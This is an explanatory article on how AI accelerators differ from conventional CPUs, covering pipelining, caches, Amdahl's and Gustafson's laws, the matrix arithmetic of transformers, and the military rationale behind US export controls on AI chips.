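# How AI chips differ from conventional processors, and why parallel computing makes them militarily important

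## What AI chips are and why governments treat them as strategic goods

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a computer chip that does the arithmetic of artificial intelligence (AI) models much faster, and with much less energy, than a central processing unit (CPU), the ordinary processor that runs the everyday software of laptops, phones and servers. Engineers design CPUs to work quickly through steps that each need the result of the one before (serial computation). AI models mostly need enormous numbers of multiplications that do not depend on one another, so a chip with enough arithmetic units can do thousands of them at once (parallel computation). The most common AI chip in data centres is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was originally designed to draw images on a screen.

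Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China, citing largely military reasons. Internet and cloud companies are the main buyers, but the chips have become strategic goods, meaning goods whose sale abroad a government restricts because they could affect military power.

### Basic terms

A transistor is a microscopic electrical switch that is either on or off, and a chip uses patterns of these switches to store and combine numbers. An Intel server processor from 2016 has 7.2 billion transistors, according to *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* (Jouppi, Young, Patil and colleagues, 2018), which describes an AI chip that Google built for itself. An instruction is one basic operation that software can request from a processor, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory, and a program is a list of instructions.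 A clock signal keeps the circuits in step. Each tick is a clock cycle, and a 2.3-gigahertz processor, like the Intel CPUs in Google's servers of that period, goes through 2.3 billion cycles per second.

Hennessy and Patterson (2019), in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, the written version of their Turing Award lecture, tie these terms together in one formula:

time per program = instructions per program × clock cycles per instruction × time per clock cycle

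A program of ten billion instructions that averages one cycle per instruction takes a little over four seconds at 2.3 gigahertz. An engineer can speed it up by cutting the number of instructions, completing more of them in each cycle, or shortening the cycle. For decades, each new generation of chips shortened the cycle almost automatically.

A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, is a large mathematical function made up of many small, similar parts called artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by stored numbers known as weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as "replace anything negative with zero". The neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training means adjusting the weights on example data until the outputs are useful. Inference means running the finished network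 on something new. Jouppi and colleagues report that training a network takes days, while a single inference takes milliseconds. The six networks that represented 95 percent of Google's inference work in 2016 had between 5 million and 100 million weights each, which is small by today's standards.

### Why the industry turned to parallel designs

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed the interval to two years. This prediction, known as Moore's Law, covers only the number of transistors, not whether they can all run fast without overheating the chip. For that, the industry relied on a pattern that Robert Dennard described in 1974. As a transistor shrinks, its power use falls in proportion to its area, so a square millimetre of silicon gives off the same heat as before.

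The power that a transistor uses in switching is roughly C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (a measure of how much charge each switching has to move), V is the voltage and f is the number of switchings per second. If engineers halve the transistor's dimensions, its capacitance halves, and they can also halve the voltage, which reduces V² to a quarter. If they then double the clock rate, which doubles f, each transistor uses ½ × ¼ × 2, or one quarter, of its original power. Four of the new transistors fit in the area of one old one, so the same area uses the same power but has four times as many transistors, each switching twice as fast.

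This stopped because voltage and current could not keep dropping without making the transistors unreliable. With the voltage fixed, the same calculation gives ½ × 1 × 2 = 1, so each transistor uses as much power as before and the same area produces four times the heat. Even if the clock rate stays the same, the heat doubles.

Sources differ slightly on when Dennard scaling ended. Jouppi and colleagues say it ended 30 years after its discovery and link the end to 2004, when the industry began replacing the single power-hungry processor on a chip with several efficient ones, called cores. Hennessy and Patterson say it slowed significantly in 2007 and had faded to almost nothing by 2012. Patterson co-wrote both articles, so the dates probably differ because the first article is about when designers changed course and the second is about measured power per unit of area.

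Either way, gains in speed slowed sharply. On a standard test of ordinary software, the fastest processor core of each year had been improving by about 52 percent annually since the mid-1980s. The rate fell to 23 percent after the break, then to 12, and by 2018 Jouppi and colleagues estimated it at 3 percent, a rate at which speed takes 20 years to double. Transistors kept getting smaller and more numerous, though more slowly than Moore had projected, so designers could build more units but could no longer make each one much faster.

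Adding cores helped ordinary software only to a limited extent. Hennessy and Patterson explain that every active core uses power whether or not it contributes to the result, and that any part of a program that has to run serially limits what the other cores can add. Cooling sets another limit, and processors stay within it by lowering their clock rate or switching off idle cores, which engineers call "dark silicon". Hennessy and Patterson concluded that large gains would have to come from chips designed for particular classes of work, which they call domain-specific architectures. Neural networks were an unusually good candidate because their arithmetic is repetitive and predictable, and the same arithmetic is used in speech recognition, translation, image analysis and many other tasks.

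### The kinds of chip

Google developed its own AI chip to meet commercial demand. In 2013 the company projected that if its users searched by voice for three minutes a day, the neural networks needed for speech recognition would double the computing load on its data centres. It bought GPUs for training, and its engineers designed, built and deployed a chip for inference, the tensor processing unit (TPU), in 15 months. The TPU has been in service since 2015. On six common workloads it ran on average 29 times as fast as a general-purpose CPU, with more than 80 times the energy efficiency, according to Hennessy and Patterson. Google designed the chip for exactly this kind of work, so the figures are not a general comparison of the two processors. The TPU also relies on a CPU in the host server to send it instructions.

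A TPU is an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip designed for one class of task. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is more flexible because its owner can reconfigure its circuits after manufacture. GPUs are fully programmable and still draw graphics, but their many arithmetic units also suit neural networks well.

What counts as an AI chip is partly a matter of convention. The usual definition comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, whose *AI Chips* (Khan and Mann, 2020) applies the term to GPUs, FPGAs and ASICs for AI, but not to CPUs. By its criterion, an AI chip is fast and efficient at AI calculations but slow and inefficient at others. A CPU can also run a neural network, and may be good enough for a simple one. In 2020, GPUs did most of the training, FPGAs mostly did inference, and designers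 could build ASICs for either. The definition also includes AI processors that share a single piece of silicon with other components, as in a phone, so "AI chip" covers both a data-centre processor that draws hundreds of watts and a small part inside a portable device.

CSET estimated that AI chips are tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient than CPUs. A thousandfold gain equals 26 years of CPU improvement at the former pace of Moore's Law.

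### The case for export controls

A companion paper, *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020), argued that the United States and its allies should treat state-of-the-art, specialised AI chips as "strategic assets". Khan separated two sources of advantage. Chips from state-of-the-art factories, which have smaller transistors, were at least 10 times as cost-effective over a three-year life as similar chips from older factories. Specialised design brought a further factor of 10 to 1,000 for training. Khan multiplied the two to get a combined factor of 100 to 10,000.

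Governments treat AI chips as strategic goods partly because they are practical to control. CSET observed that general-purpose AI software, datasets and algorithms are poor targets for export controls, which leaves the hardware. By Khan's figures, only 8.5 percent of the world's chip-making capacity could produce state-of-the-art AI chips, and American, Taiwanese and South Korean firms controlled essentially all the factories that could do it. AI chips would therefore be convenient to control even if their military value were modest, so that value needs separate evidence.

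The most influential statement of that value comes from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022), which writes the country's export controls. In the preamble to its October 2022 rule, BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing systems to "improve the speed and accuracy of its military decision making, planning, and logistics", and also in autonomous military systems, such as those for "cognitive electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence, and jamming". BIS said China also used them to "improve calculations in weapons design and testing", including for nuclear weapons and hypersonic and other advanced missiles, and to analyse battlefield effects. BIS gave the surveillance of Chinese citizens as a further reason for the rule, though this concerns human rights more than weapons.

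BIS stated these uses as present fact, but in that passage it described no particular system that a reader could check. It also grouped "advanced computing items" with supercomputers, the room-sized machines on which scientists run their largest calculations. The two overlap, since many supercomputers contain GPUs, but engineers can build a supercomputer from CPUs alone. Officials were worried about supercomputers first. The same rule notes that the government restricted four Chinese organisations in 2015 over supercomputers believed to be used in nuclear explosive work, and five more in 2019 over very large computers with military ties. That history supports a concern about weapons simulation, but it is weaker evidence about AI chips themselves.

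### Three routes from chip to weapon

The uses that BIS listed connect chips to weapons in several ways. In simulation, engineers compute how a warhead explodes or how a missile behaves at hypersonic speed (above five times the speed of sound), and the computer stays in the laboratory. In AI for weapons and targeting systems, a model runs close to the fighting, for instance in a jammer that adapts to an unfamiliar radar signal.

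The remaining route from chips to military use is through general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and software agents. Companies train these models for many tasks, and armed forces can then adopt them. This route is hard to find in the 2022 rule, which appeared some weeks before ChatGPT. Its references to planning and logistics could include such models, but narrower software can also help with those tasks. BIS made the idea explicit a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), arguing that advanced models trained on the chips could improve the design and use of weapons.

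By November 2026 this had become the main argument. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS extended the controls to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It warned of models that could help in "developing more effective weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons", and of cyber-espionage and disinformation. (The rule uses "super intelligence" where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence", following a presidential order on terminology.) BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, saying they do not pose the same threat. The same chips can run both kinds of system, so the exemption depends on how the chips are used.

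Policy has loosened as well as tightened. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell China chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, a data-centre GPU, by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, subject to conditions on supply, security and testing. The main reason BIS gave was American leadership in AI, and its explanation contained no list of weapons. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sees a long-term expansion of the controls since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts".

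Each route depends on different properties of a chip, so each has to be judged separately. Weapons simulation generally needs high-precision, 64-bit numbers and fast links between many processors. A drone or missile needs a small chip that produces results quickly and uses little power. Training a general-purpose model takes thousands of data-centre chips with very fast memory, but it can use shorter, less precise numbers.

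Jouppi and colleagues give the peak rate of Google's first TPU as 92 trillion operations per second on eight-bit whole numbers, about 35 times that of the Intel CPU they compared it with. Physicists' simulations use floating-point arithmetic, which handles numbers with fractional parts. For that, they list 1.3 trillion operations per second for the CPU and no figure for the TPU, so the CPU would have been the better chip for simulating a warhead.

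## How a conventional processor works through a program

Google's first TPU had a far higher peak rate of arithmetic than the Intel CPU it was compared with, in large part because the two chips use their transistors differently. Most of a CPU's transistors help shorten the waits that occur when one step of a program needs the result of another.

### A short program, step by step

Suppose a bank charges a fee on every overdrawn account. The balances lie one after another in memory, and for each balance the processor carries out these instructions:

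1. Load the balance from memory.
2. If the balance is zero or more, jump to instruction 5.
3. Subtract the fee from the balance.
4. Store the new balance in memory.
5. Move on to the address of the next balance.
6. If any balances remain, jump back to instruction 1.

The two instructions that begin with "if" are branches, meaning that the processor has to test something before it knows which instruction comes next.

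Every instruction goes through the same cycle. The processor first fetches it from memory, using an address that it keeps in a counter. It then decodes the instruction, working out from the bits which operation to perform and where the inputs are. The inputs are usually in registers, storage slots inside the processor that hold one number each. Next the processor executes the operation, which is the only step that does the arithmetic the program calls for. Finally, it writes the result back to a register, where later instructions can use it. For the subtraction, the processor fetches and decodes the instruction, reads the balance and the fee from their registers, subtracts, and writes the difference over the old balance.

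Within one account, most instructions have to wait for earlier ones. The processor must load the balance before testing it, test it before determining whether to charge the fee, and subtract the fee before storing the new balance. The accounts do not depend on one another, however, so in principle the processor could work on many at once. Other software has less work that can be done at the same time. If the bank goes through one customer's payments in order and refuses any that exceed the balance, each decision depends on the balance left after the previous one.

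The waits vary widely in length. Course slides from the University of San Francisco give typical latencies, meaning the time a single operation takes from start to finish. Adding two whole numbers takes one clock cycle, multiplying them takes three to five, and dividing them takes 12 to 40 or more. Loading a number from main memory takes 100 to 300 cycles or more. A core that can complete four instructions per cycle could have finished 400 to 1,200 in that time, so a processor that simply waited for each load would be idle most of the time.

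### How a modern core shortens the waits

**Pipelining** overlaps the processing of successive instructions, as on an assembly line. While the processor executes one instruction, it decodes the next and fetches the one after that. The textbook pipeline has five stages, including a separate one for memory access. If each stage takes one clock cycle, six instructions take 30 cycles one after another but only 10 in the pipeline. Each instruction still takes five cycles, but once the pipeline is full, the processor completes one every cycle. Modern cores have longer pipelines and start several instructions per cycle, so a core with 15 stages that starts four per cycle can have 60 in progress. Pipelining needs extra circuitry to hold unfinished work between stages. *Efficient Embedded Computing* (Dally, Balfour, Black-Shaffer and colleagues, 2008) found that, in a simple embedded processor, passing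 an instruction down the pipeline took slightly more energy than an average arithmetic operation.

To keep its pipeline full, a processor must keep fetching instructions, but at a branch it cannot yet determine which ones come next. According to the San Francisco slides, a core fetches another 10 to 20 instructions before it determines which way the branch goes. With **branch prediction**, the core records what each branch did recently, predicts that it will behave similarly, and starts on the predicted instructions. If the prediction is wrong, the core discards that work and starts again from the branch.

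In the fee program, the branch at the end of the loop is easy to predict, since it jumps back every time except the last. How well the core can predict the balance test depends on how many accounts are overdrawn. If one account in fifty is overdrawn, a core that always predicts "in credit" is right 98 percent of the time. If half of them are overdrawn, in random order, it is wrong about half the time. With a penalty of 15 cycles per error, these wrong predictions add an average of 7.5 cycles per account to a loop of no more than six instructions.

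In the slides' example of typical software, about one instruction in six is a branch. With 95 percent accuracy and the same 15-cycle penalty, the loss is 15 × 0.05 ÷ 6, or 0.125 cycles per instruction. A core that completes four instructions per cycle needs only 0.25 cycles for each, so the errors reduce its speed by a third. Long pipelines make the problem worse because they hold several unresolved branches at once. With 15 in progress, a core has to predict each one with 99.3 percent accuracy to get all 15 right nine times out of ten. On a set of standard test programs, an Intel Core i7 discarded an average of 19 percent of its instructions because of wrong predictions. It wasted a larger share of its energy, because it also had to restore its state from before each error.

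**Out-of-order execution** lets a core work around an instruction that is waiting for data. The core holds a group of upcoming instructions, tracks which inputs each one still lacks, and runs whichever are ready. It then makes the results final in the original order, so the program's outcome is unchanged. While the first balance is coming from memory, the core can request the second and then the third, so the long waits overlap. This helps much less with the customer's payments, because each decision depends on the one before.

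The tracking takes a lot of circuitry, and the amount grows faster than the number of instructions. A core that accepts four instructions at a time has to compare the inputs of each with the outputs of those ahead of it. If every instruction has two inputs, that takes 12 comparisons for four instructions and 56 for eight.

**Caches** shorten the longest wait. A cache is a small, fast memory on the chip that keeps copies of data the program has used recently or is likely to need soon. It copies main memory in blocks, usually of 64 bytes. If a balance takes eight bytes, one slow trip to memory brings in eight balances, and the next seven loads are quick. CPUs generally have several levels of cache, each larger and slower than the one before. According to the San Francisco slides, a load takes three to five cycles from the first level and 10 to 15 from the second.

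Caches take up a lot of silicon. Tom's Hardware's *AMD's 256-core Epyc 9996 'Venice' claims up to a 3.4x jump* reports that AMD's server processors of 2026 have up to 1,024 megabytes of third-level cache. The standard circuit for one bit of cache has six transistors, so a cache of that size needs about 52 billion, seven times as many as the entire 2016 Intel processor mentioned earlier. Caches also often account for about half of a processor's energy use. Reading from a 32-kilobyte cache takes roughly 200 times as much energy as adding two 32-bit whole numbers. Caches are still worth having, because reading from main memory takes about ten times as much energy as reading from even the largest cache.

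This leaves little of the chip for arithmetic. According to the programming guide from Nvidia, which sells GPUs, CPUs devote a larger share of their transistors to caching and flow control than GPUs do, and a smaller share to processing data. Arithmetic also uses little of the energy. It took only 6 percent of the total in the processor that Dally and colleagues analysed, which was a much simpler design than a server CPU.

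Intel and Hewlett-Packard tried to do without some of this machinery in a processor called Itanium. It relied on the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions, to find operations that could run side by side and bundle them in advance. Itanium did well on highly structured numerical programs but struggled with ordinary software, because a compiler cannot predict which loads will miss the cache or which way a branch will go. The elaborate hardware in a CPU is there to handle that uncertainty, so it does little for more predictable programs.

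### The parallel hardware inside a CPU

Current CPUs also calculate in parallel, so CSET's summary that AI chips calculate "in parallel rather than sequentially, as in CPUs" is too simple. A single core overlaps dozens of instructions, and a server chip has many cores. AMD's white paper on its Venice generation of server processors (2026) gives a maximum of 256 cores and 512 threads. A thread is a sequence of instructions that belong together, and each of these cores can alternate between two threads, so that one can use the arithmetic units while the other waits for data.

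Each core also has vector units, which apply one instruction to several numbers at once. AVX-512, the widest version on Intel and AMD processors, handles 512 bits at a time, enough for eight 64-bit numbers or sixteen 32-bit ones. In a vector version of the fee program, one instruction loads eight balances, another compares all eight with zero, and a third subtracts the fee only where the balance is negative. This removes the hard-to-predict branch and the wrong predictions it caused. If all 256 cores run a vector instruction on 32-bit numbers, the chip works on 4,096 numbers at once.

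Some CPUs now also have matrix units, which multiply whole blocks of numbers and are meant for neural networks. Intel introduced its version, Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), with its Sapphire Rapids server processors. xpu.pub's *Matrix Multiplication Comes to x86* (2026) reports that an AMX unit takes up 12 percent of total CPU area, a large share for a general-purpose chip whose owner may never run a neural network. Intel and AMD have since agreed on a common standard, the AI Compute Extensions (ACE), for the x86 processors both companies make. AMD's white paper lists support for ACE as a future feature.

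A CPU can be the better choice for some AI work. Tom's Hardware's *Intel and AMD's new ACE CPU extensions* cites small models and tasks where a single user needs a quick answer, because running them on the CPU avoids the delay of moving data to a GPU and back. As more CPUs include matrix units, the distinction between a CPU and an AI chip becomes less clear, which matters for export rules that must separate the two.

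Software has to be written to take advantage of this hardware, though, and much of it is not. Programmers made a matrix multiplication in Python, a popular programming language, run more than 62,000 times faster on a multicore Intel processor. Rewriting it in the language C made it 47 times faster. Spreading the work over the cores made it about 7 times faster again, arranging the data to suit the caches a further 20 times, and using the vector instructions a further 9 times.

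The two kinds of chip differ in how they balance latency, the time taken to finish one task, against throughput, the number of tasks finished per second. Take a hypothetical CPU with 10 cores, each of which finishes a task in one microsecond, and a GPU with 1,000 simpler units that each need 10 microseconds. The CPU finishes a single task ten times as fast as the GPU, but the GPU finishes a million independent tasks ten times as fast as the CPU, because it completes 100 per microsecond and the CPU completes 10.

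According to Nvidia's guide, a GPU runs each thread more slowly than a CPU does in exchange for much greater total throughput. The guide lists "a few tens" of parallel threads for a CPU and thousands for a GPU. The CPU figure is out of date for the largest server chips, such as AMD's 256-core chip, which runs 512 threads. But each of those cores still has its own hardware for finishing a single thread quickly, and designers of throughput chips leave most of that hardware out to make room for more arithmetic units.

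### Amdahl's law

How much a program gains from extra units depends on how much of it can run in parallel. Let the whole program take one unit of time on a single processor, and let *p* be the share of that time spent on work that can be divided up. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, is serial. With *n* processors, the parallel part takes *p*/*n* and the serial part takes as long as before:

time on *n* processors = (1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*

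The speed-up is the old time, which is 1, divided by the new time:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

For *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 1,000, the new time is 0.05 + 0.00095 = 0.05095, and the speed-up is about 19.6. On average, 98 percent of the hardware does no useful work. For *p* = 0.999 with the same *n*, the speed-up is about 500. As *n* grows without limit, *p*/*n* approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *p*).

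| Parallel share *p* | 10 processors | 100 processors | 1,000 processors | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 9.9 | 91.0 | 500.3 | 1,000 |

Even a tiny sequential part of a program can take a significant share of the running time once the rest is made faster. In a program that compresses video to the H.264 standard, the final coding stage, which is sequential, took only 1.6 percent of the running time. Vector instructions and similar additions made the other stages roughly 10 to 30 times faster but the final one only 1.1 times faster. If the stages ran one after another, the final one would then take about a fifth of the total time.

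The law is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, although his short paper, Amdahl (1967), contains no equation. He was defending the single fast processor against colleagues who thought it had reached its limits. About 40 percent of the instructions in production runs went on what he called data management housekeeping, which seemed to be sequential. He thought a specialised system might halve this share but would be most unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Halving it would leave 20 percent of the original time and limit the speed-up to five times, while cutting it to a third would allow a little over seven. Amdahl also expected the irregular boundaries and uneven materials of real physical problems to slow a parallel machine by a further three to ten times, roughly.

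He concluded that effort spent on parallel speed "is wasted" unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much. The formula supports this for programs with a substantial serial part. With *p* = 0.95 and 1,000 processors, doubling the number of processors raises the speed-up from 19.6 to 19.8. Running the serial part on a core twice as fast instead raises it to 38.5. This is a good reason to keep a fast CPU alongside even a very large number of parallel units.

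### Gustafson's reply

Two decades later, a group at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, got results on a 1,024-processor machine that seemed to contradict the law. The serial share of their three programs was between 0.4 and 0.8 percent, for which Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speed-ups of 1,021 for a beam stress calculation, 1,020 for a surface wave simulation and 1,016 for unstable fluid flow.

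Gustafson explained that Amdahl's formula assumes the problem stays the same size, whereas scientists who get a larger machine generally use it for a larger problem. They choose a finer grid or simulate more steps, adjusting the calculation until it fills the time they have. The parallel part of the work therefore grows with the machine, while loading the program and other serial tasks take about as long as before.

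His formula therefore starts from the time on the parallel machine. Let *s* be the share of that time spent on serial work and 1 − *s* the share spent on parallel work. A single processor would need *n* times as long for the parallel part, so

scaled speed-up = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *n*

With *s* = 0.05 and *n* = 1,000, this gives about 950, against 19.6 from Amdahl's formula with apparently the same serial share. The results differ because Amdahl's formula takes the 5 percent as a share of the running time on one processor, while this one takes it as a share of the time on all 1,000. A single processor would need 950.05 units of time for the enlarged problem, and the serial part would take 0.05 of them, or about 0.005 percent. Putting that share into Amdahl's formula also gives 950. The two laws are therefore mathematically consistent, and the dispute was about how people use computers.

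Amdahl's law applies when the task is fixed and the aim is to finish it sooner, as when a user is waiting for one answer or a control system has to react within milliseconds. Gustafson exaggerated when he claimed that such fixed-size problems hardly occur "except when doing academic research". Gustafson's law applies when the time is fixed and the aim is to do more within it. A bank would gain little from spreading one customer's payments over a thousand processors, but it could keep them all busy if it had a thousand times as many customers.

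Enlarging the problem does not always keep the running time constant, however. In many physical simulations, halving the distance between grid points requires halving the time step too, to keep the calculation stable. A three-dimensional grid then has eight times as many points and needs twice as many steps, each starting from the result of the last. With eight times as many processors, each step takes as long as before, but the whole run takes twice as long.

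## Why the arithmetic of AI models can be done in parallel

Extra arithmetic units help only if a program has enough independent steps to keep them busy. AI models do, because nearly all of their work is multiplying matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), in which millions of separate sums can be done at the same time. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason GPUs suit AI better than CPUs do.

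### A layer worked by hand

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a list of numbers. Real lists have thousands of entries, but suppose that each token has only two and that a layer has only two neurons. Neuron A has the weights 4 and −1, and neuron B has the weights 2 and −3. Each neuron multiplies the token's numbers by its weights and adds the products:

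| | Neuron A (4, −1) | Neuron B (2, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 (1, 2) | 1 × 4 + 2 × (−1) = 2 | 1 × 2 + 2 × (−3) = −4 |
| Token 2 (3, 1) | 3 × 4 + 1 × (−1) = 11 | 3 × 2 + 1 × (−3) = 3 |

This is how mathematicians define the product of two matrices. Each entry in the result combines one row of the first matrix (a token's numbers) with one column of the second (a neuron's weights), so running the layer on all the tokens means multiplying a matrix of inputs by a matrix of weights. If the neurons replace negative results with zero, the −4 becomes 0 and the other results stay the same.

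None of the four sums uses the result of another, so four people could each work out one, in any order, without consulting the others.

For matrices of any size, let the first have *m* rows and *k* columns, and the second *k* rows and *n* columns. The result has *m* × *n* entries. Each entry takes *k* multiply-accumulates, in which the processor multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Engineers count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, which gives the formula in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021):

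operations = 2 × *m* × *k* × *n*

For the small layer, the formula gives 16 operations, made up of eight multiplications and eight additions. Doing the calculation by hand takes only four additions, because the first product in each sum has nothing to be added to, but the difference is negligible when each sum has thousands of products.

### A layer of realistic size

When a layer of 4,096 neurons processes a text of 2,048 tokens, each represented by 4,096 numbers, it uses 16.8 million weights to produce 2,048 × 4,096, or about 8.4 million, outputs. This takes 2 × 2,048 × 4,096 × 4,096, or about 68.7 billion, operations. Each output can be computed without knowing any of the others.

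Within each output, the processor still has to multiply before it can add, but it can do most of the addition in parallel. If it adds the 4,096 products in pairs, it has 2,048 sums after the first round, 1,024 after the second and a single total after the twelfth. Including the initial multiplication, the longest chain of dependent steps is 13.

In computer science, the "work" is the total number of operations, and the "span" is the length of the longest chain in which each operation depends on the one before. The textbook chapter *Parallel Algorithms* uses the two to measure parallelism. Here the work is 68.7 billion and the span is 13, so an ideal machine could do an average of more than five billion operations per step.

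No chip has close to five billion arithmetic units, so the pairwise addition is often unnecessary. Suppose a chip has 10,000 units, each of which completes one multiply-accumulate per clock cycle. Each unit can compute about 839 different outputs, adding up the products one after another. At 2.3 gigahertz, the layer takes about 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 15 seconds on a single unit. The chip is almost exactly 10,000 times faster, provided the numbers reach the units in time.

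Unlike the balances in the previous section's overdraft program, the results in the layer never determine which instruction comes next. The programmer knows in advance which numbers the chip will multiply and where they are in memory, and the number of operations is the same for any text of the same length. CSET describes the calculations in AI algorithms as "identical, predictable, independent". A CPU's machinery for predicting branches and reordering instructions does little to speed up such work.

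The bank's accounts were also independent of one another, so independence alone does not set neural networks apart. Their arithmetic differs more from approving one customer's payments, which the bank did in order. Adding up 4,096 payments takes 12 rounds, but approving them takes 4,096 steps.

### Attention

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that combines layers like the one above with an operation called attention. Attention brings information from other tokens into each token's list of numbers, so that, for example, the numbers for "it" can reflect the noun that "it" stands for. The calculation has four steps:

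1. Multiply each token's numbers by three weight matrices, which gives three new lists called the query, the key and the value.
2. Multiply each token's query by the keys of the other tokens and add the products, which gives a score for every pair of tokens.
3. Convert each token's scores into positive shares that add up to one, using a function called softmax.
4. For each token, multiply the values by these shares and add them up.

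Every step except the softmax is a matrix multiplication. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a language model for research into computer code, treats the softmax's computation as negligible compared with that of the multiplications before and after it. According to *Tuning*, training material from ENCCS, transformers consist "almost entirely" of matrix multiplication, which probably uses more computing time than almost any other algorithm.

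The formula for matrix multiplication also gives the number of operations in attention. With 2,048 tokens and lists of 4,096 numbers, computing the scores takes 2 × 2,048 × 4,096 × 2,048 operations, or about 34.4 billion, and combining the values takes the same number. The total is 68.7 billion, the same as for the single layer worked out above. The weight matrices in a standard transformer layer together take 12 times as many operations, so attention between tokens adds about a twelfth to the operations needed for the weights.

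This proportion changes with the length of the text. The computation for the weights grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but the number of pairs grows with the square of that number. With 16 times as many tokens (32,768), the weights need 16 times as much computation and the pairs 256 times as much, so attention becomes the larger part. *CWM* halves the figure for attention, because a language model relates each token only to itself and earlier ones. Either way, the extra work is also matrix multiplication and can run in parallel.

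### Training and the factor of six

Training repeats a cycle that begins with the forward pass, in which the model processes some text and predicts each next token. The training software then measures the error in those predictions. In the backward pass, it goes through the layers from last to first and calculates each weight's gradient, which is how a small change in that weight would affect the error. The software then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

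The gradients are also sums of products. In the small example, neuron A's first weight multiplied the input 1 for the first token and 3 for the second. Suppose each unit added to neuron A's output would raise the error by 0.5 for the first token and lower it by 0.1 for the second. The gradient of that weight is then 1 × 0.5 + 3 × (−0.1) = 0.2, so the software reduces the weight a little.

*TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on AI models for Earth observation, gives the calculation for a whole layer. *X* is the matrix of inputs, *W* the weights and *G* the gradients of the outputs, which come from the layer above. A raised T means that a matrix's rows and columns are swapped.

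outputs = *X* × *W*

gradients of the inputs = *G* × *W*ᵀ

gradients of the weights = *X*ᵀ × *G*

The software uses the gradients of the weights to adjust this layer and passes the gradients of the inputs down to the layer below. Each of the three lines is a matrix multiplication that takes two operations per weight per token, so a full cycle takes six. For the layer with 16.8 million weights and 2,048 tokens, the total is about 206 billion operations.

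This gives a widely used estimate for a whole training run:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used the formula to study how language models improve with size, data and computing power. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. (Researchers usually say "parameters", which are mostly weights.) *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Leiserson, 2018), gives a peak of 836 billion operations per second for a server with 18 CPU cores. At that rate, the training run would take more than 200,000 years.

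The formula is an approximation. Kaplan and colleagues omitted the work on pairs of tokens because their texts were short, usually 1,024 tokens. The formula also assumes a dense model, one that uses all its weights on every token. Some large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so only the weights in use should be counted. The chips may also do more arithmetic than the formula includes, because developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again during the backward pass. This amounts to an additional forward pass, which raises the factor from six to eight, according to the 2021 paper on training with GPU clusters.

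### What has to happen in order

A model's layers run one after another because each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. This limits parallel computing only mildly when the text is long. A transformer layer has very roughly 100 steps that must be done in order, so a model with 100 layers has about 10,000. If that model processes 2,048 tokens, each represented by a list of 4,096 numbers, it does about 89 trillion operations in one forward pass.

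Training steps must also run in sequence, because each step adjusts the weights that the previous one produced. Kaplan and colleagues normally trained their models for 250,000 steps. Each step used a batch of 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, so the hardware could process about half a million tokens in parallel before the weights changed.

A larger batch gives a more reliable gradient, so the model needs fewer training steps, but some minimum number of steps remains however large the batch is. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best compromise between time and total computation was a batch of roughly one to two million tokens for their largest models, near the end of training.

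Kaplan and colleagues also estimated how a developer should use more computation. They found that a million times as much should go into a model about 24,000 times as large and batches about 28 times as large, with only about 1.5 times as many steps. If that is right, nearly all the added computation can be done in parallel. However, they extrapolated from small models, the largest of which had 1.5 billion weights. They also observed that, because of hardware constraints, researchers usually trained smaller models for longer than these estimates recommend.

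Parallel computation is most restricted when a finished model writes a reply, because it cannot start computing the tenth token until it has produced the ninth. During training, the whole text already exists, so the model can predict the second token from the first, the third from the first two, and so on, all in the same pass. It can process a user's prompt in parallel for the same reason.

The matrix of inputs then shrinks to a single row. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons, one token takes 33.6 million operations, 1/2,048 of the earlier figure. The 4,096 outputs are still independent, but the chip has to fetch all 16.8 million weights from memory for this small amount of arithmetic, so most of its arithmetic units are likely to be idle until the data arrives.

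### Batching and long reasoning

Companies that run language models get around this by batching, or processing many users' requests together. If 2,048 users are each waiting for their next token, the server can stack their 2,048 lists of numbers into one matrix. The layer then requires 68.7 billion operations, the same as for a text of 2,048 tokens, and the chip can use each weight it fetches for every user in the batch.

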